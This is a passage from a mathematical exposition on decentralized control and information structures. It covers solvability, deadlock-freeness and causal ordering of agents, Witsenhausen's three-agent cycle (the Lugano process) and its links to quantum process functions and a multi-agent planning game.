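Now suppose the structure fails for some pair u and u′, so every agent that acts differently in them also sees something different. Let each such agent choose u′ₖ when it sees what it would see in u′, and uₖ otherwise. Let every other agent always take the action it takes in both. Under this profile, each agent does its part of u if the others do theirs, and the same is true of u′. Both are therefore solutions, so the structure is not solvable. This half of the proof also works for infinite sets.

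The copying pair has four joint actions and therefore six pairs to compare.

| Joint actions compared | Who acts differently while seeing the same? |
|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | agent 2, who sees u₁ = 0 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | agent 2, who sees u₁ = 1 |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | agent 1, who sees u₂ = 0 |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | agent 1, who sees u₂ = 1 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | nobody |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | nobody |

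In the last two rows, both agents change their action and both notice that the other has changed. The construction in the proof turns the pair (0,0) and (1,1) into the profile "both copy", and the pair (0,1) and (1,0) into "both do the opposite". These are the two profiles with two solutions.

The three-agent example with the state-dependent order passes the test, because for any two different joint actions in the same state, some agent acts differently while seeing the same thing. In state 0, agent 1 always sees 0, agent 2 sees u₁, and agent 3 sees only the state. The agent who acts differently while seeing the same thing is agent 1 if u₁ differs, agent 2 if u₁ is the same but u₂ differs, and agent 3 if only u₃ differs. The same argument works in state 1 with agents 1 and 2 exchanged. The ring of three fails the test, because between (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) every agent acts differently and every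 agent sees the difference.

Comparing pairs of joint actions can take far less work than checking every policy profile. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, which makes 523,776 pairs per state. If each agent sees the actions of all nine others, it has 512 cells and 2⁵¹² policies, and the number of profiles has more than 1,500 digits. The comparisons are independent, so many computers can share them. If a pair fails, it immediately gives a profile with two solutions. The counting law guarantees that a profile with no solution also exists, but the failing pair does not directly give one.

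### With two agents, solvability guarantees an order

Witsenhausen's three-agent deadlock showed that a solvable structure need not allow any order of acting. He also proved that a solvable structure with two agents always allows one, and the pairwise test gives a short proof. Fix a state, and suppose that neither agent can go first because each one's information depends on the other's action. Then agent 2 has two actions, a and b, that agent 1 can tell apart, and agent 1 has two actions, c and d, that agent 2 can tell apart. Compare the joint actions (c, a) and (d, b). Each agent acts differently in the two and also sees something different, so the pair fails the test and some profile has two solutions. Hence in each state of a solvable two-agent structure, at least one agent's information does not depend on the other's action, and that agent can go first.

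This can be checked by hand for two agents with two actions each. Suppose each agent sees one bit that depends only on the other's action. Each bit can be always 0, always 1, the other's action or its opposite, so there are sixteen combinations. Dourdent and colleagues count twelve solvable ones, which are those where at least one agent sees a constant bit. In the remaining four, each agent can work out what the other did, as in the copying pair.

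The theorem depends on the agents' information being classical. Baumeler and Wolf describe a game, devised by Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner, in which two parties each hold a random bit and a coin decides which of them has to guess the other's. If one party acts before the other, the first can only guess at random when the coin picks it, so the pair wins at most three times in four. In a theory that assumes ordinary quantum mechanics for each party but no overall order between them, they can win about 85% of the time. With classical information, two parties cannot win more than three times in four, even without an overall order.

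The proof does not extend to three agents. Agent 1 may be able to notice agent 2's choice only when agent 3 makes a particular choice, so the differences the proof combines need not all be visible at once. Suppose each of three agents has two actions and sees one bit computed from the other two agents' actions. Of the 4,096 ways to compute the three bits, Dourdent and colleagues count 744 that are solvable, and in 64 of those no agent can go first.

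## Causal orderings and freedom from deadlock

A solvable information structure determines what every agent will do, but the agents may still be unable to act because they wait for one another forever. This happens in 64 of the three-agent arrangements that Dourdent and colleagues counted, although an outside observer could solve the closed-loop equation. Andersland and Teneketzis looked for conditions on the information structure that rule out such deadlock, whatever policies the agents use. They compared deadlock-freeness (DF), causal implementability (CI) and causality (C), the last of which Witsenhausen had defined in 1971. All three require a workable order of acting, but they differ in what the order may depend on.

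### Three conditions on the order

An order is a list of all N agents, s = (s₁, …, s_N). For any agent j, let P(j) be the set of agents ahead of j in the list. For joint actions u and v, "v = u on P(j)" means that every agent in P(j) takes the same action in both.

An information structure is deadlock-free if, for every policy profile and every state, there is an order in which no agent's action depends on itself or on a later action. In symbols, for every γ and ω there must be an order and a joint action u such that, for each agent j,

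γⱼ(ω, v) = uⱼ whenever v = u on P(j).

The formula covers every joint action v that is still possible when agent j's turn comes. If j's policy prescribes the same action for all of them, j can act without waiting for anyone else.

Checking DF directly means going through all the policy profiles. CI refers only to what agents can tell apart. Let Iⱼ(ω, u) be the cell of agent j's information field that contains the configuration (ω, u). An order function φ assigns an order to each configuration. A structure has property CI if there is an order function φ such that, for every configuration (ω, u) and every agent j,

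(ω, v) ∈ Iⱼ(ω, u) whenever v = u on P(j),

where P(j) contains the agents ahead of j in the order φ(ω, u). When j's turn comes, all the configurations that are still possible lie in a single cell, so later actions cannot change what j sees.

Unlike CI, C restricts how φ picks the order, since the choice of who acts next must depend only on the state and the actions already taken. The state alone must determine the first agent, the state and the first agent's action must determine the second, and so on. In symbols, if φ(ω, u) begins with s₁, …, sₖ, and v = u on {s₁, …, sₖ₋₁}, then φ(ω, v) must also begin with s₁, …, sₖ.

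Witsenhausen stated C so that it also makes sense for infinite sets. Take any possible beginning s₁, …, sₖ, and let B be the set of configurations whose order begins that way. Let 𝓕 be the collection of events about the state and the actions of s₁, …, sₖ₋₁. C requires

E ∩ B ∈ 𝓕 for every event E in agent sₖ's information field.

This means that, given who has acted and who is acting now, any event agent sₖ can observe depends only on the state and the earlier actions. Taking E to be the whole configuration space gives B ∈ 𝓕, which is the additional condition on the order function.

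### How many order functions work

In the earlier example of three agents whose order depends on the state, agent 1 sees ω·u₂, agent 2 sees (1 − ω)·u₁ and agent 3 sees ω. This example satisfies all three conditions. The workable orders are (1,2,3), (1,3,2) and (3,1,2) in state 0, and (2,1,3), (2,3,1) and (3,2,1) in state 1.

An order function chooses one of six orders at each of the sixteen configurations, so there are 6¹⁶ (about 2.8 trillion) order functions. At each configuration, three of the six orders are compatible with CI, so 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 order functions satisfy CI.

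Most of these could not be used to schedule the agents' actions. For example, let φ assign the order (1,2,3) throughout state 0. In state 1, let it assign (3,2,1) if u₂ = 1 and (2,1,3) if u₂ = 0. Every order works where φ assigns it, so φ satisfies CI. But in state 1, anyone following φ would need to know agent 2's action before deciding whether agent 2 should act first. Teneketzis uses an order function of this kind to show that CI and C differ.

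Only 25 order functions satisfy C. In state 0, either agent 1 or agent 3 acts first. If agent 1 does, then for each of its two actions either agent 2 or agent 3 may come next, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. If agent 3 acts first, agent 1 must come next, which gives one more, for a total of five. State 1 also has five possibilities, by the same count with agents 1 and 2 exchanged, and 5 × 5 = 25.

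Each condition requires only one suitable order function φ, and this structure has 25 that satisfy both C and CI. The structure therefore has property C, even though another order function satisfies CI but not C.

### Applying the policies repeatedly

Andersland and Teneketzis proved that CI is equivalent to DF and implies SM (solvability with measurability). Under CI, one can find the solution by starting from any guess at the joint action, applying all the policies to it at once, and then applying them again to each new joint action. With N agents, N passes are enough.

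In the three-agent example, suppose agent 1 does the opposite of its signal, while agents 2 and 3 copy theirs. Each pass then turns (u₁, u₂, u₃) into (1 − ω·u₂, (1 − ω)·u₁, ω). The iteration starts from the guess (0,1,0) in both states.

| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | (0,1,0) | (0,1,0) |
| After pass 1 | (1,0,0) | (0,0,1) |
| After pass 2 | (1,1,0) | (1,0,1) |
| After pass 3 | (1,1,0) | (1,0,1) |

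In state 0, the signals of agents 1 and 3 don't depend on anyone's action, so the first pass gives their final actions, 1 and 0. Agent 2 copies the guess u₁ = 0, so its first action is wrong. On the second pass it copies agent 1's actual action and changes to 1. In state 1, agents 2 and 3 reach their final actions on the first pass. Agent 1 responds to the guess u₂ = 1 on the first pass and corrects its action on the second.

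The general argument is similar. Fix a policy profile and a state, and let φ satisfy CI. Suppose that after some number of passes the actions of a set A of agents have settled, meaning they stay the same on every later pass. At the start, A is empty. Let j be the first agent outside A in the order that φ assigns to the current joint action. Everyone ahead of j is in A, so their actions will not change. By CI, what j sees depends only on the state and those actions. Its policy therefore prescribes the same action on the next pass and all later ones, so j's action settles too. At least one more action settles on each pass, so all have settled after N passes. A further pass changes nothing, so the result solves the closed-loop equation.

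The order that φ assigns may change from one pass to the next. The argument still holds, because it uses φ only to find one more agent whose action is about to settle.

Some systems need all N passes. If agent 1 sees nothing and always chooses 1, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2, then the guess (0,0,0) becomes (1,0,0), then (1,1,0), then (1,1,1). Without CI, the guess may never settle. If two agents see and copy each other, a starting guess of (0,1) becomes (1,0), then returns to (0,1), and the cycle repeats forever.

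It remains to show that there is only one solution. Suppose u and v both solve the equation in the same state ω, and we go through the agents in the order φ(ω, u). The first agent's information does not depend on any action, so it takes the same action in u and v. The second agent sees at most the state and the first agent's action, so it also takes the same action in both. Repeating this argument for each remaining agent shows that u = v.

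The measurability of the solution map also follows from the passes. If they start from the same guess in every state, the solution map is the result of applying the policies N times. Each application is measurable, so their composition is too. This argument works for any spaces of states and actions, including those for which nobody knows whether S implies SM.

CI also implies DF. At the solution u, the agents can act in the order φ(ω, u), since each agent's information depends only on the state and the actions of the agents before it. The passes calculate the solution, and the agents never take the provisional actions they produce.

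### Building a deadlock

For the converse, suppose a structure lacks property CI. Then at some configuration (ω, u), no order works. We fix the state ω and try to build an order by letting agents act one at a time, each taking its action in u. At each step, we choose any agent whose information no longer depends on the actions still to come. This process must stop before everyone has acted, since otherwise it would produce a workable order. When it stops, the information of each remaining agent still depends on what the remaining group will do.

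Now suppose every agent takes its action in u if it sees what it would see at (ω, u), and otherwise takes some different action. Agents outside the stuck group can act as before. For each agent in the group, some choice of actions by the group would change what the agent sees and therefore what it does. None of them can go next, so this policy profile deadlocks and the structure is not deadlock-free. The construction requires each agent to have at least two actions, which is an assumption of the intrinsic model.

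Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, with no uncertainty. Agent 3 sees nothing, agent 1 sees u₃·u₂ and agent 2 sees u₃·u₁. If agent 3 chooses 0, the other two both see 0 and can act in either order. If agent 3 chooses 1, agents 1 and 2 see each other's actions in full, so neither can go first. Four of the eight configurations (u₁, u₂, u₃) therefore have a workable order and four have none. In the construction for (1,1,1), agent 3 chooses 1 and agents 1 and 2 each choose the value they see, so once agent 3 has acted, the other two wait for each other.

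A designer could avoid this deadlock by making agent 3 always choose 0. The structure still fails CI, because CI must hold at every configuration, including those a sensible team would avoid.

### Choosing who goes next

An order function that satisfies CI may depend on actions that nobody has taken yet, as in the example above. C forbids this, so C implies CI. Andersland and Teneketzis proved in 1992 that the two conditions are equivalent when there are only countably many states and actions.

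Under CI, some agent can always act next. Once some of the agents have acted, we can fill in arbitrary actions for the others and look up the order that φ assigns to the resulting configuration. The first agent in that order who has not yet acted needs only the state and the actions already taken, so it can act now. A timetable can therefore always choose the lowest-numbered agent who can act now. This choice depends only on the state and the past, as C requires. In the three-agent example, the rule gives the order (1,2,3) in state 0 and (2,1,3) in state 1, which is one of the 25 order functions counted above.

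With a continuum of actions, the rule still picks an agent in every situation, but C also requires that the situations in which the rule picks a given agent form an event. To check whether agent j can act now, we compare what j would see under all possible later actions. There may be uncountably many such actions, so the situations that pass the comparison need not form an event. Teneketzis reports that CI is also known to imply C for two agents, and in 1996 he listed the general case as an open question.

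Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel (2022), in *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited*, addressed this question for standard Borel spaces, a class that includes countable sets, the real line and its intervals. They assign each turn to an "imaginary agent", which stands for whichever real agent acts at that turn. The imaginary agents always act in the same order, so they form a sequential system even if the real agents do not.

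To write out the translation for the three-agent example with the orders (1,2,3) and (2,1,3), let ū₁, ū₂ and ū₃ be the actions taken on the three turns.

| Turn | Who acts in state 0 | Who acts in state 1 | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 1 | agent 2 | 0 |
| 2 | agent 2 | agent 1 | ū₁ |
| 3 | agent 3 | agent 3 | ω |

In the last column, the order no longer depends on the state. That dependence is now in the policies, because the action on the first turn is γ₁(0) in state 0 and γ₂(0) in state 1. The real agents need not know which turn they are taking. Agent 1 uses the same policy on turn 1 in state 0 as on turn 2 in state 1. Mrani-Zentar and colleagues imagine an umpire who knows whose turn it is.

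Their order functions can also depend on actions. In one three-agent example, part of the state determines whether agent 1 or agent 2 starts. If agent 1 starts, agent 3 goes next when u₁ = 1, and agent 2 goes next when u₁ = 0. Agent 3 can act before agent 2 when u₁ = 1 because the only thing it would learn about agent 2's action is whether u₁ and u₂ are both 0, which u₁ = 1 already rules out.

A system that satisfies CI also satisfies C once the agents' signals are relabelled so that no two agents can ever receive the same one. The signal on each turn then identifies the agent who receives it. Under CI, the signal depends only on the state and on earlier actions, so the identity of the agent does too, which is what C requires. The original and relabelled systems have the same policies and the same costs.

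Their result is weaker than the countable theorem because it gives C for a rebuilt system rather than the original, and because it uses versions of CI and C stated in terms of turns. They show that the original CI implies their version only when the spaces are countable.

Their short proof also does not explain why CI survives the relabelling. Suppose two agents see nothing, and an order function puts agent 1 first exactly when u₂ = 0. Under the old labels, both agents receive the same blank signal, so the signal on each turn is constant and their version of CI holds. If the agents have different labels, the signal on the first turn reveals whether u₂ = 0, and CI fails for that order function. Letting agent 1 always go first fixes this case, but the proof gives no general method for finding a replacement order function.

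A sequential structure has an order function that is the same at every configuration, and a constant function cannot depend on later actions, so every sequential structure has property C. The full chain is

sequential ⇒ C ⇒ CI ⇔ DF ⇒ SM ⇒ S.

CI implies C for countable spaces, and for standard Borel spaces in the modified sense of Mrani-Zentar and colleagues. S implies SM in the two cases covered in the previous section. The three-agent example has property C but is not sequential. Witsenhausen's three-agent deadlock has property SM but not DF.

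### Which games have a tree

These results also determine which games have an extensive form, game theorists' term for Kuhn's trees. Teneketzis states that a game with finitely many decisions has a game tree if and only if its information structure has property CI. This criterion does not depend on the payoffs.

Suppose first that the structure has property CI. Nature chooses the state at the root of the tree. At every later point, the rule for choosing who goes next selects an agent, and the tree has one branch for each of that agent's actions. Each complete path then corresponds to one configuration. What the agent sees at a point does not depend on how the game continues, so the point belongs to one of that agent's cells. Grouping the points that belong to the same cell gives the information sets of the game, the sets of points that a player cannot tell apart.

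Conversely, suppose a game has a tree. Each configuration determines one path through the tree, and the agents on that path appear in a definite order. Who comes next and what that agent can see depend only on the path so far. The tree therefore defines an order function that satisfies CI.

A tree for the three-agent example has two branches at the root, sixteen end points and fourteen points where an agent acts. With the orders (1,2,3) in state 0 and (2,1,3) in state 1, the information sets are as follows.

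| Agent | Sees | Points in the information set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | state 0, acting first; state 1, after agent 2 chose 0 |
| 1 | 1 | state 1, after agent 2 chose 1 |
| 2 | 0 | state 1, acting first; state 0, after agent 1 chose 0 |
| 2 | 1 | state 0, after agent 1 chose 1 |
| 3 | 0 | state 0, after any choices by agents 1 and 2 (four points) |
| 3 | 1 | state 1, after any choices by agents 1 and 2 (four points) |

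Agent 1 and agent 2 can each see 0 without knowing whether they act first or second. Agent 1's information set comes first in one part of the tree and agent 2's comes first in another, so neither comes wholly before the other. Kuhn's rules allow this because they only forbid two points of the same information set from lying on one path.

Kuhn also used the word "agent", but as Heymann and colleagues point out, he gave each information set its own agent. The three agents here would be six in his sense. Each of the 25 order functions that satisfy C gives a different tree for the same structure, so each tree includes choices about order that the information does not determine.

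The copying pair has no tree. Whichever agent stood at the first point would already have to know the other's action.

### Waiting for either of two agents

When several orders work, some of the agents could act at the same time, which could make the system faster. The constraints on which agents must wait for which others form a partial order. They can be drawn as a chart with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second has to wait for the first. In state 0 of the three-agent example, the chart has a single arrow from agent 1 to agent 2, because the three orders that work are exactly those in which agent 1 acts before agent 2.

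In his 1996 survey, Teneketzis asked when the workable order functions can be recovered from one such chart for each configuration, a question that goes back to Witsenhausen. Teneketzis and Andersland (2000) showed in *On Partial Order Characterizations of Information Structures* that this is not possible in general.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 see nothing, agent 3 sees the product u₁·u₂, and agents 1 and 2 both choose 0. Once either of them has acted, the product has to be 0, so agent 3 can act without waiting for the other. The workable orders are (1,2,3), (2,1,3), (1,3,2) and (2,3,1). In a chart where arrows show which agent must act before which, an arrow from agent 1 to agent 3 would wrongly exclude (2,3,1), an arrow from agent 2 to agent 3 would wrongly exclude (1,3,2), and an arrow between agents 1 and 2 would also exclude orders that work. But a chart with no arrows allows agent 3 to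 go first, before the product is determined. Agent 3 has to wait for whichever of the other two acts first, and a chart of arrows cannot express this.

The example is sequential, since agents 1, 2 and 3 can always act in that order, so the difficulty doesn't come from a varying order. Teneketzis and Andersland conclude that the partial-order descriptions sometimes used in computer science are not always correct, and they give a sufficient but not necessary condition for a chart to work.

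### Signals that arrive late

The equivalence of CI and DF concerns information fields, but in a real system the information comes from physical devices. Teneketzis gives a two-agent example in which the fields satisfy CI but the system still deadlocks. The agents depend on each other in the same way as agents 1 and 2 above.

Suppose a sensor calculates agent 1's signal, ω·u₂. A well-designed sensor reports 0 as soon as it receives either ω = 0 or u₂ = 0. A simpler sensor waits for both numbers and multiplies them. Once both numbers have arrived, the two sensors always give the same answer, so they induce the same cells, and CI holds for both. In state 0, however, agent 2 has to wait for agent 1, and the simpler sensor does not report agent 1's signal until agent 2 has acted. The system deadlocks, even though ω = 0 already determines that signal. In state 1, the simpler sensor does not cause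 deadlock, because agent 2 can act first.

Teneketzis suggests that a system satisfying CI will run without deadlock if each agent's sensor reports its signal as soon as the state and the actions of earlier agents, in some order that CI allows, determine it. Such a sensor must monitor several combinations of inputs at once, so it needs more input ports and processors than one that waits for all its inputs. Faster reporting also lets more agents act at the same time. Teneketzis left open how to balance that speed against the cost of the sensors.

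## Unique answers without an order, and orders without a unique answer

A better sensor cannot end a deadlock if no signal is determined until an agent has acted. Witsenhausen's three-agent example has this property. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and there is no uncertainty. Agent 1 sees (1 − u₂)u₃, agent 2 sees (1 − u₃)u₁ and agent 3 sees (1 − u₁)u₂. Each agent's signal is 1 only if the next agent in the cycle 1, 2, 3 chooses 0 and the one after that chooses 1.

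| Joint action (u₁, u₂, u₃) | Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Agent 3 sees | "All copy" prescribes | "All do the opposite" prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | **(0,0,0)** | (1,1,1) |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1,0,0) | (0,1,1) |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0,0,1) | (1,1,0) |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0,0,1) | (1,1,0) |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0,1,0) | (1,0,1) |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1,0,0) | (0,1,1) |
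| (1,1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0,1,0) | (1,0,1) |
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0,0,0) | **(1,1,1)** |

If all three agents copy their signals, the only solution is (0,0,0), because that is the only row where the signals equal the joint action. If all three do the opposite of their signals, the only solution is (1,1,1).

The pairwise test shows that the other 62 profiles also have exactly one solution. It requires that, for any two different joint actions, some agent acts differently while seeing the same signal. Two rows with identical signals pass because their joint actions differ. If agent 1 sees 1 in one row and agent 2 sees 1 in the other, agent 3 sees 0 in both but chooses 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The same argument works for the other two pairs of agents. When (0,0,0) or (1,1,1) is compared with a row where agent 1 sees 1, agents 2 and 3 see 0 in both rows. They choose 0 and 1 in the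 latter row but choose the same action as each other in (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), so one of them acts differently. By symmetry, the same holds for rows where agent 2 or agent 3 sees 1.

Yet no agent can go first. Agent 1 sees 0 if agents 2 and 3 both choose 0, but sees 1 if agent 3 switches to 1. What agents 2 and 3 see depends on the other agents' choices in the same way, so property CI fails at all eight joint actions.

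Most policy profiles avoid the deadlock because some agent ignores its signal. If agent 1 always chooses 0, agent 2's signal is 0 whatever agent 3 does, and the agents can act in the order 1, 2, 3. If agent 1 always chooses 1, agent 3's signal is 0, and they can act in the order 1, 3, 2. All three agents get stuck waiting only in the eight profiles where each agent either copies its signal or does the opposite. These profiles still have solutions. For example, if agent 1 does the opposite of its signal and the others copy theirs, the solution is (1,1,0).

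Teneketzis presents the example with two states of nature. The agents depend on each other in only one of them, and in the other every signal is constant. A team that tested its policies only in the state with constant signals would not detect the problem.

### Why the cycle is consistent

Agent 3's action determines the direction of influence between agents 1 and 2. If u₃ = 0, agent 1 sees 0 and agent 2 sees u₁, so influence runs from agent 1 to agent 2. If u₃ = 1, agent 2 sees 0 and agent 1 sees 1 − u₂, so influence runs from agent 2 to agent 1. Likewise, agent 1's action determines the direction between agents 2 and 3, and agent 2's action determines the direction between agents 3 and 1.

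In every solvable three-agent structure, for each fixed action of any one agent, influence between the other two runs at most one way. This condition is not sufficient for solvability, because the ring of three agents that fails the pairwise test also meets it but is not solvable. Baumeler, Costa and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reversible time travel with freedom of choice* that the condition was both necessary and sufficient.

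With three agents and one-bit signals, Witsenhausen's cycle is essentially the only solvable structure without a first mover. Of the 744 solvable structures in the census by Dourdent and colleagues, 64 have no first mover, and we can count the other 680 by hand. If agent 1's signal is constant, it has two possible values. For each of agent 1's two actions, the other agents must then form one of the 12 solvable two-agent structures, which gives 2 × 12 × 12 = 288 structures. The same number have a constant signal for agent 2, and the same again for agent 3. For each pair of agents, 64 structures have constant signals for both, and 8 structures have three constant signals. Correcting for the double counting gives

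3 × 288 − 3 × 64 + 8 = 680.

All of these have a workable order, because once the first agent has acted, the remaining two form a solvable structure and so can always be ordered.

The remaining 64 are relabelled copies of the cycle. The eight joint actions can be drawn as the corners of a cube. In the cycle, nobody sees a 1 at two opposite corners, and the other six corners form three pairs joined by edges, with each agent seeing a 1 at one pair. A cube has four pairs of opposite corners, and for each there are two ways to pair off the other six corners, one for each direction round the cycle. Exchanging 0 and 1 in any of the agents' signals gives eight variants of each arrangement, so there are 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 copies.

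### The same formulas in physics

Quantum physicists call the cycle the Lugano process. It is the standard example of a process function, their term for a solvable information structure without uncertainty. Dourdent and colleagues credit the example to Mateus Araújo and Adrien Feix, who communicated it privately in 2014. Baumeler and Wolf later found it while examining the extreme cases of such processes. Dourdent and colleagues do not mention Witsenhausen, who published his example in 1971, when they trace its origin. The cycle also underlies the cyclic causal model in which Heymann and colleagues found an independence that an earlier method misses. They added random noise to the signals and solved the model by trying all eight combinations and keeping the only consistent one.

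The cycle has a use in quantum measurement. Three parties each hold a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. A party can measure whether its qubit is 0 or 1, or whether it is + or −, but the wrong measurement gives a random result and destroys the original state. The three qubits are in one of eight possible states. In two of these, the qubits are all 0 or all 1. In the other six, two parties hold a 0 and a 1 in a particular arrangement and the third holds + or −. For example, party 1 holds + or − exactly when party 2 holds 0 and party 3 holds 1, which is also when agent 1 sees 1 in the table above.

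If each party asks "+ or −?" when its signal is 1 and "0 or 1?" otherwise, the cycle lets them identify the state every time. Parties who can only measure their own qubits and telephone each other cannot do this, because one of them must measure first without knowing which question to ask. Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*, proved that every process function without a causal order corresponds to a set of states that such parties cannot reliably tell apart and in which each local state belongs to only one possible question, and vice versa. Two-agent process functions always have an order, so no two-party set of this type exists.

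### What a team could earn without an order

*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) uses the cycle to earn more reward in a planning problem. The problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in artificial intelligence in which several agents with separate observations and memories act repeatedly on a shared environment and collect a common reward.

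In Wilson's problem, three agents are arranged in a circle, and each has a random bit xᵢ that never changes. In each round, agent i gives an answer yᵢ and then observes xᵢ. If at most one bit is 1, each agent has to answer with the previous agent's bit. If two or three bits are 1, each has to answer with the opposite of the next agent's bit. The team's reward is 1 if all three answers are right and 0 otherwise. Warm-up rounds without rewards let each agent learn its own bit before the reward rounds begin.

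If the bits replace the actions in the table above, the signals are the correct answers. For bits (1,0,1), for instance, the correct answers are (1,0,0). With the cycle, the agents therefore win every time if each uses its bit as its action and its signal as its answer.

Ordinary agents do worse because one of them has to answer first. Suppose agent 1 does. Its correct answer is 1 only if x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, which is one of four equally likely cases. Its best answer is therefore 0, which is right three times in four. Whether the team can avoid further mistakes depends on which agent answers next.

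- If x₁ = 0, agent 2's correct answer is 0 whatever x₃ is. Agent 2 answers and passes on x₂, which is agent 3's correct answer.
- If x₁ = 1, agent 3's correct answer is 0 whatever x₂ is. Agent 3 answers and passes on x₃, and agent 2's correct answer is 1 − x₃.

A team that lets the first agent's bit choose the order therefore wins ¾ of the time. If the order is fixed in advance, the second agent sometimes has to guess as well, and the team can win at most ⅝ of the time. Wilson proves that a team acting in a definite order, even one that varies with the agents' actions, can earn at most ¾ per reward round on average, while the cycle earns 1.

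The gap depends on a rule that an agent's memory may store only its own observations, although within a round it may also use what the others have passed on. Without that rule, every agent could learn both of the others' bits from two warm-up rounds, in the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, and the advantage would vanish. Wilson leaves open whether any planning problem of practical interest has such a gap, and how an agent could efficiently find or learn a policy without an order. The proof also takes the cycle as given and does not explain how to build it.

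### What it would take to build one

Agents who each act once, at a definite place and time in ordinary spacetime, cannot carry out the cycle. Kunjwal and Oreshkov (2023), in *Nonclassicality in correlations without causal order*, explain that such agents obey the causal inequalities, limits like Wilson's ¾ that follow from assuming some definite order. The cycle exceeds these limits with ordinary bits, so exceeding them does not by itself show quantum behaviour, though physicists once hoped it would, as with the better-known Bell inequalities. Kunjwal and Oreshkov therefore propose a stricter test, which checks whether any classical process that is consistent for all local actions could have produced the results.

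Baumeler, Costa and colleagues describe how the cycle would work with closed timelike curves, paths into their own past that general relativity permits in theory. Each agent works in a small region of ordinary spacetime, where it receives an input, acts on it, and produces an output. The outputs of the three regions enter a part of spacetime that contains the loops, interact there, and come out as the regions' inputs. Each agent is then in both the past and the future of the other two, and all three remain free to act as they choose.

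One objection is that fundamental physical laws are reversible, while the cycle is not. Its eight joint actions produce only four combinations of signals, so one cannot recover the actions from the signals. Baumeler and colleagues fix this by adding a source in the past, whose values are added to the signals, and a sink in the future, which records the actions. The signals and the record together then determine everything else. They prove that every process function has a reversible extension of this kind, which answers the objection, but nobody knows whether closed timelike curves exist.

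Agents without a time machine can imitate the cycle by discarding some of their runs. They receive three randomly guessed signals and act, and the run is kept only if their actions would have produced those signals. Whatever the agents' policies, exactly one of the eight possible guesses is consistent, so on average one run in eight is kept. For the copying pair, two of the four possible guesses are consistent if both agents copy, but none is if one copies and the other does the opposite. Physicists can use the same procedure, which they call post-selection, with quantum systems. Post-selection reproduces the statistics of the cycle, but the agents still acted in the discarded runs, which matters if their actions cannot be undone.

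Laboratories have taken another route, in which a quantum particle controls the order of two operations and neither order definitely occurs. *GPU-accelerated semidefinite programming for causal games* (2026) describes the meaning of these experiments as still debated. The disagreement is about what counts as one action. Supporters count an operation as a single use of the device even when it is spread over several moments. *Fundamental limits for realising quantum processes in spacetime* (2024) proves that, if relativistic causality holds, even these realisations have a finer description in which the order is definite and contains no cycle. In team theory, where each agent makes one decision once, the finer description has more than three agents, and they have an ordinary order. The theorem doesn't settle whether the coarser description is legitimate, since one may still care mainly about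 the three operations.

Weaker versions of the cycle are easier to obtain. *Simulating Noncausality with Quantum Control of Causal Orders* (2025) derives from the Lugano process a circuit in which a quantum system controls the order. No random mixture of definite orders can describe this circuit. Its results still satisfy the causal inequalities, so it could not win Wilson's game every time.

### An order without a first step

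The opposite failure occurs when agents can be ordered so that each knows only the past, but their policies still do not determine what happens. This is possible only with infinitely many agents, because there may then be no first agent to start from. With finitely many, we can find the first agent's action and substitute it into the later policies, one agent at a time.

Suppose someone can act at any moment after noon, but not at noon itself. Each moment counts as a separate agent, which sees everything done at earlier moments. Time orders the agents in a single way, fixed in advance. Suppose the person's policy is "act now if and only if I have never acted before". If they never act, they violate the policy, which required them to act at every moment. If they act at some moment, say one minute past noon, they cannot have acted earlier. But then they had not acted before half a minute past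 either, so they should have acted then. No outcome is therefore consistent with the policy.

The policy "act now if and only if I have acted at every earlier moment" has infinitely many outcomes. Never acting is consistent, because at every moment there are earlier moments at which the person did not act. Always acting is also consistent, as is acting at every moment up to and including any time c and then stopping.

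Allowing action at noon fixes only the first policy. Under that policy, the person acts at noon, when there is no past, and never again. Under the second policy, they also act at noon but can still stop at any later time. Noon is now the first moment, but no moment comes immediately after it or after any other, because there is always another moment in between. So what happens at one moment doesn't determine what happens next.

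The general condition is that the agents are well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty set of them has an earliest member. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is a well-order, although it never ends. If the agents are well-ordered and each sees only earlier actions, every policy profile has exactly one solution. Suppose a profile had two. Some agent would be the earliest to act differently in them. Everyone before that agent would act the same in both, so the agent would see the same thing and its policy would prescribe the same action, which is a contradiction. A solution exists because we can fill in the actions in order, since at each stage there is an earliest agent whose action is still missing.

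Now suppose each agent sees all earlier actions and can choose 0 or 1, and some set S of agents has no earliest member. Let everyone outside S choose 0. If each agent in S chooses 1 exactly when all earlier members of S chose 1, all of S choosing 1 and all of S choosing 0 are both solutions. If each instead chooses 1 exactly when no earlier member of S chose 1, there is no solution, by the argument about the moments after noon. So when agents see all earlier actions, every policy profile has exactly one solution if and only if the order is a well-order.

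An order of acting can fail to give a unique answer even in discrete time. If the agents are numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and each copies the one before, then everyone may choose 0 or everyone may choose 1. Heymann and colleagues see no formal difficulty in extending the intrinsic model to infinitely many agents, but an order of acting would then no longer guarantee property S.

### Restricting the policies or the tree

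One remedy is a reaction delay. If what the person does now can depend only on what happened at least one second ago, then what they do in each second after noon depends only on what happened by the start of that second. The seconds 1, 2, 3, … are well-ordered, so every policy has one outcome. But the delay changes what the policies do. Someone who follows "act now if and only if I had never acted up to one second ago" acts continuously for the whole first second, although the rule was meant to produce a single action.

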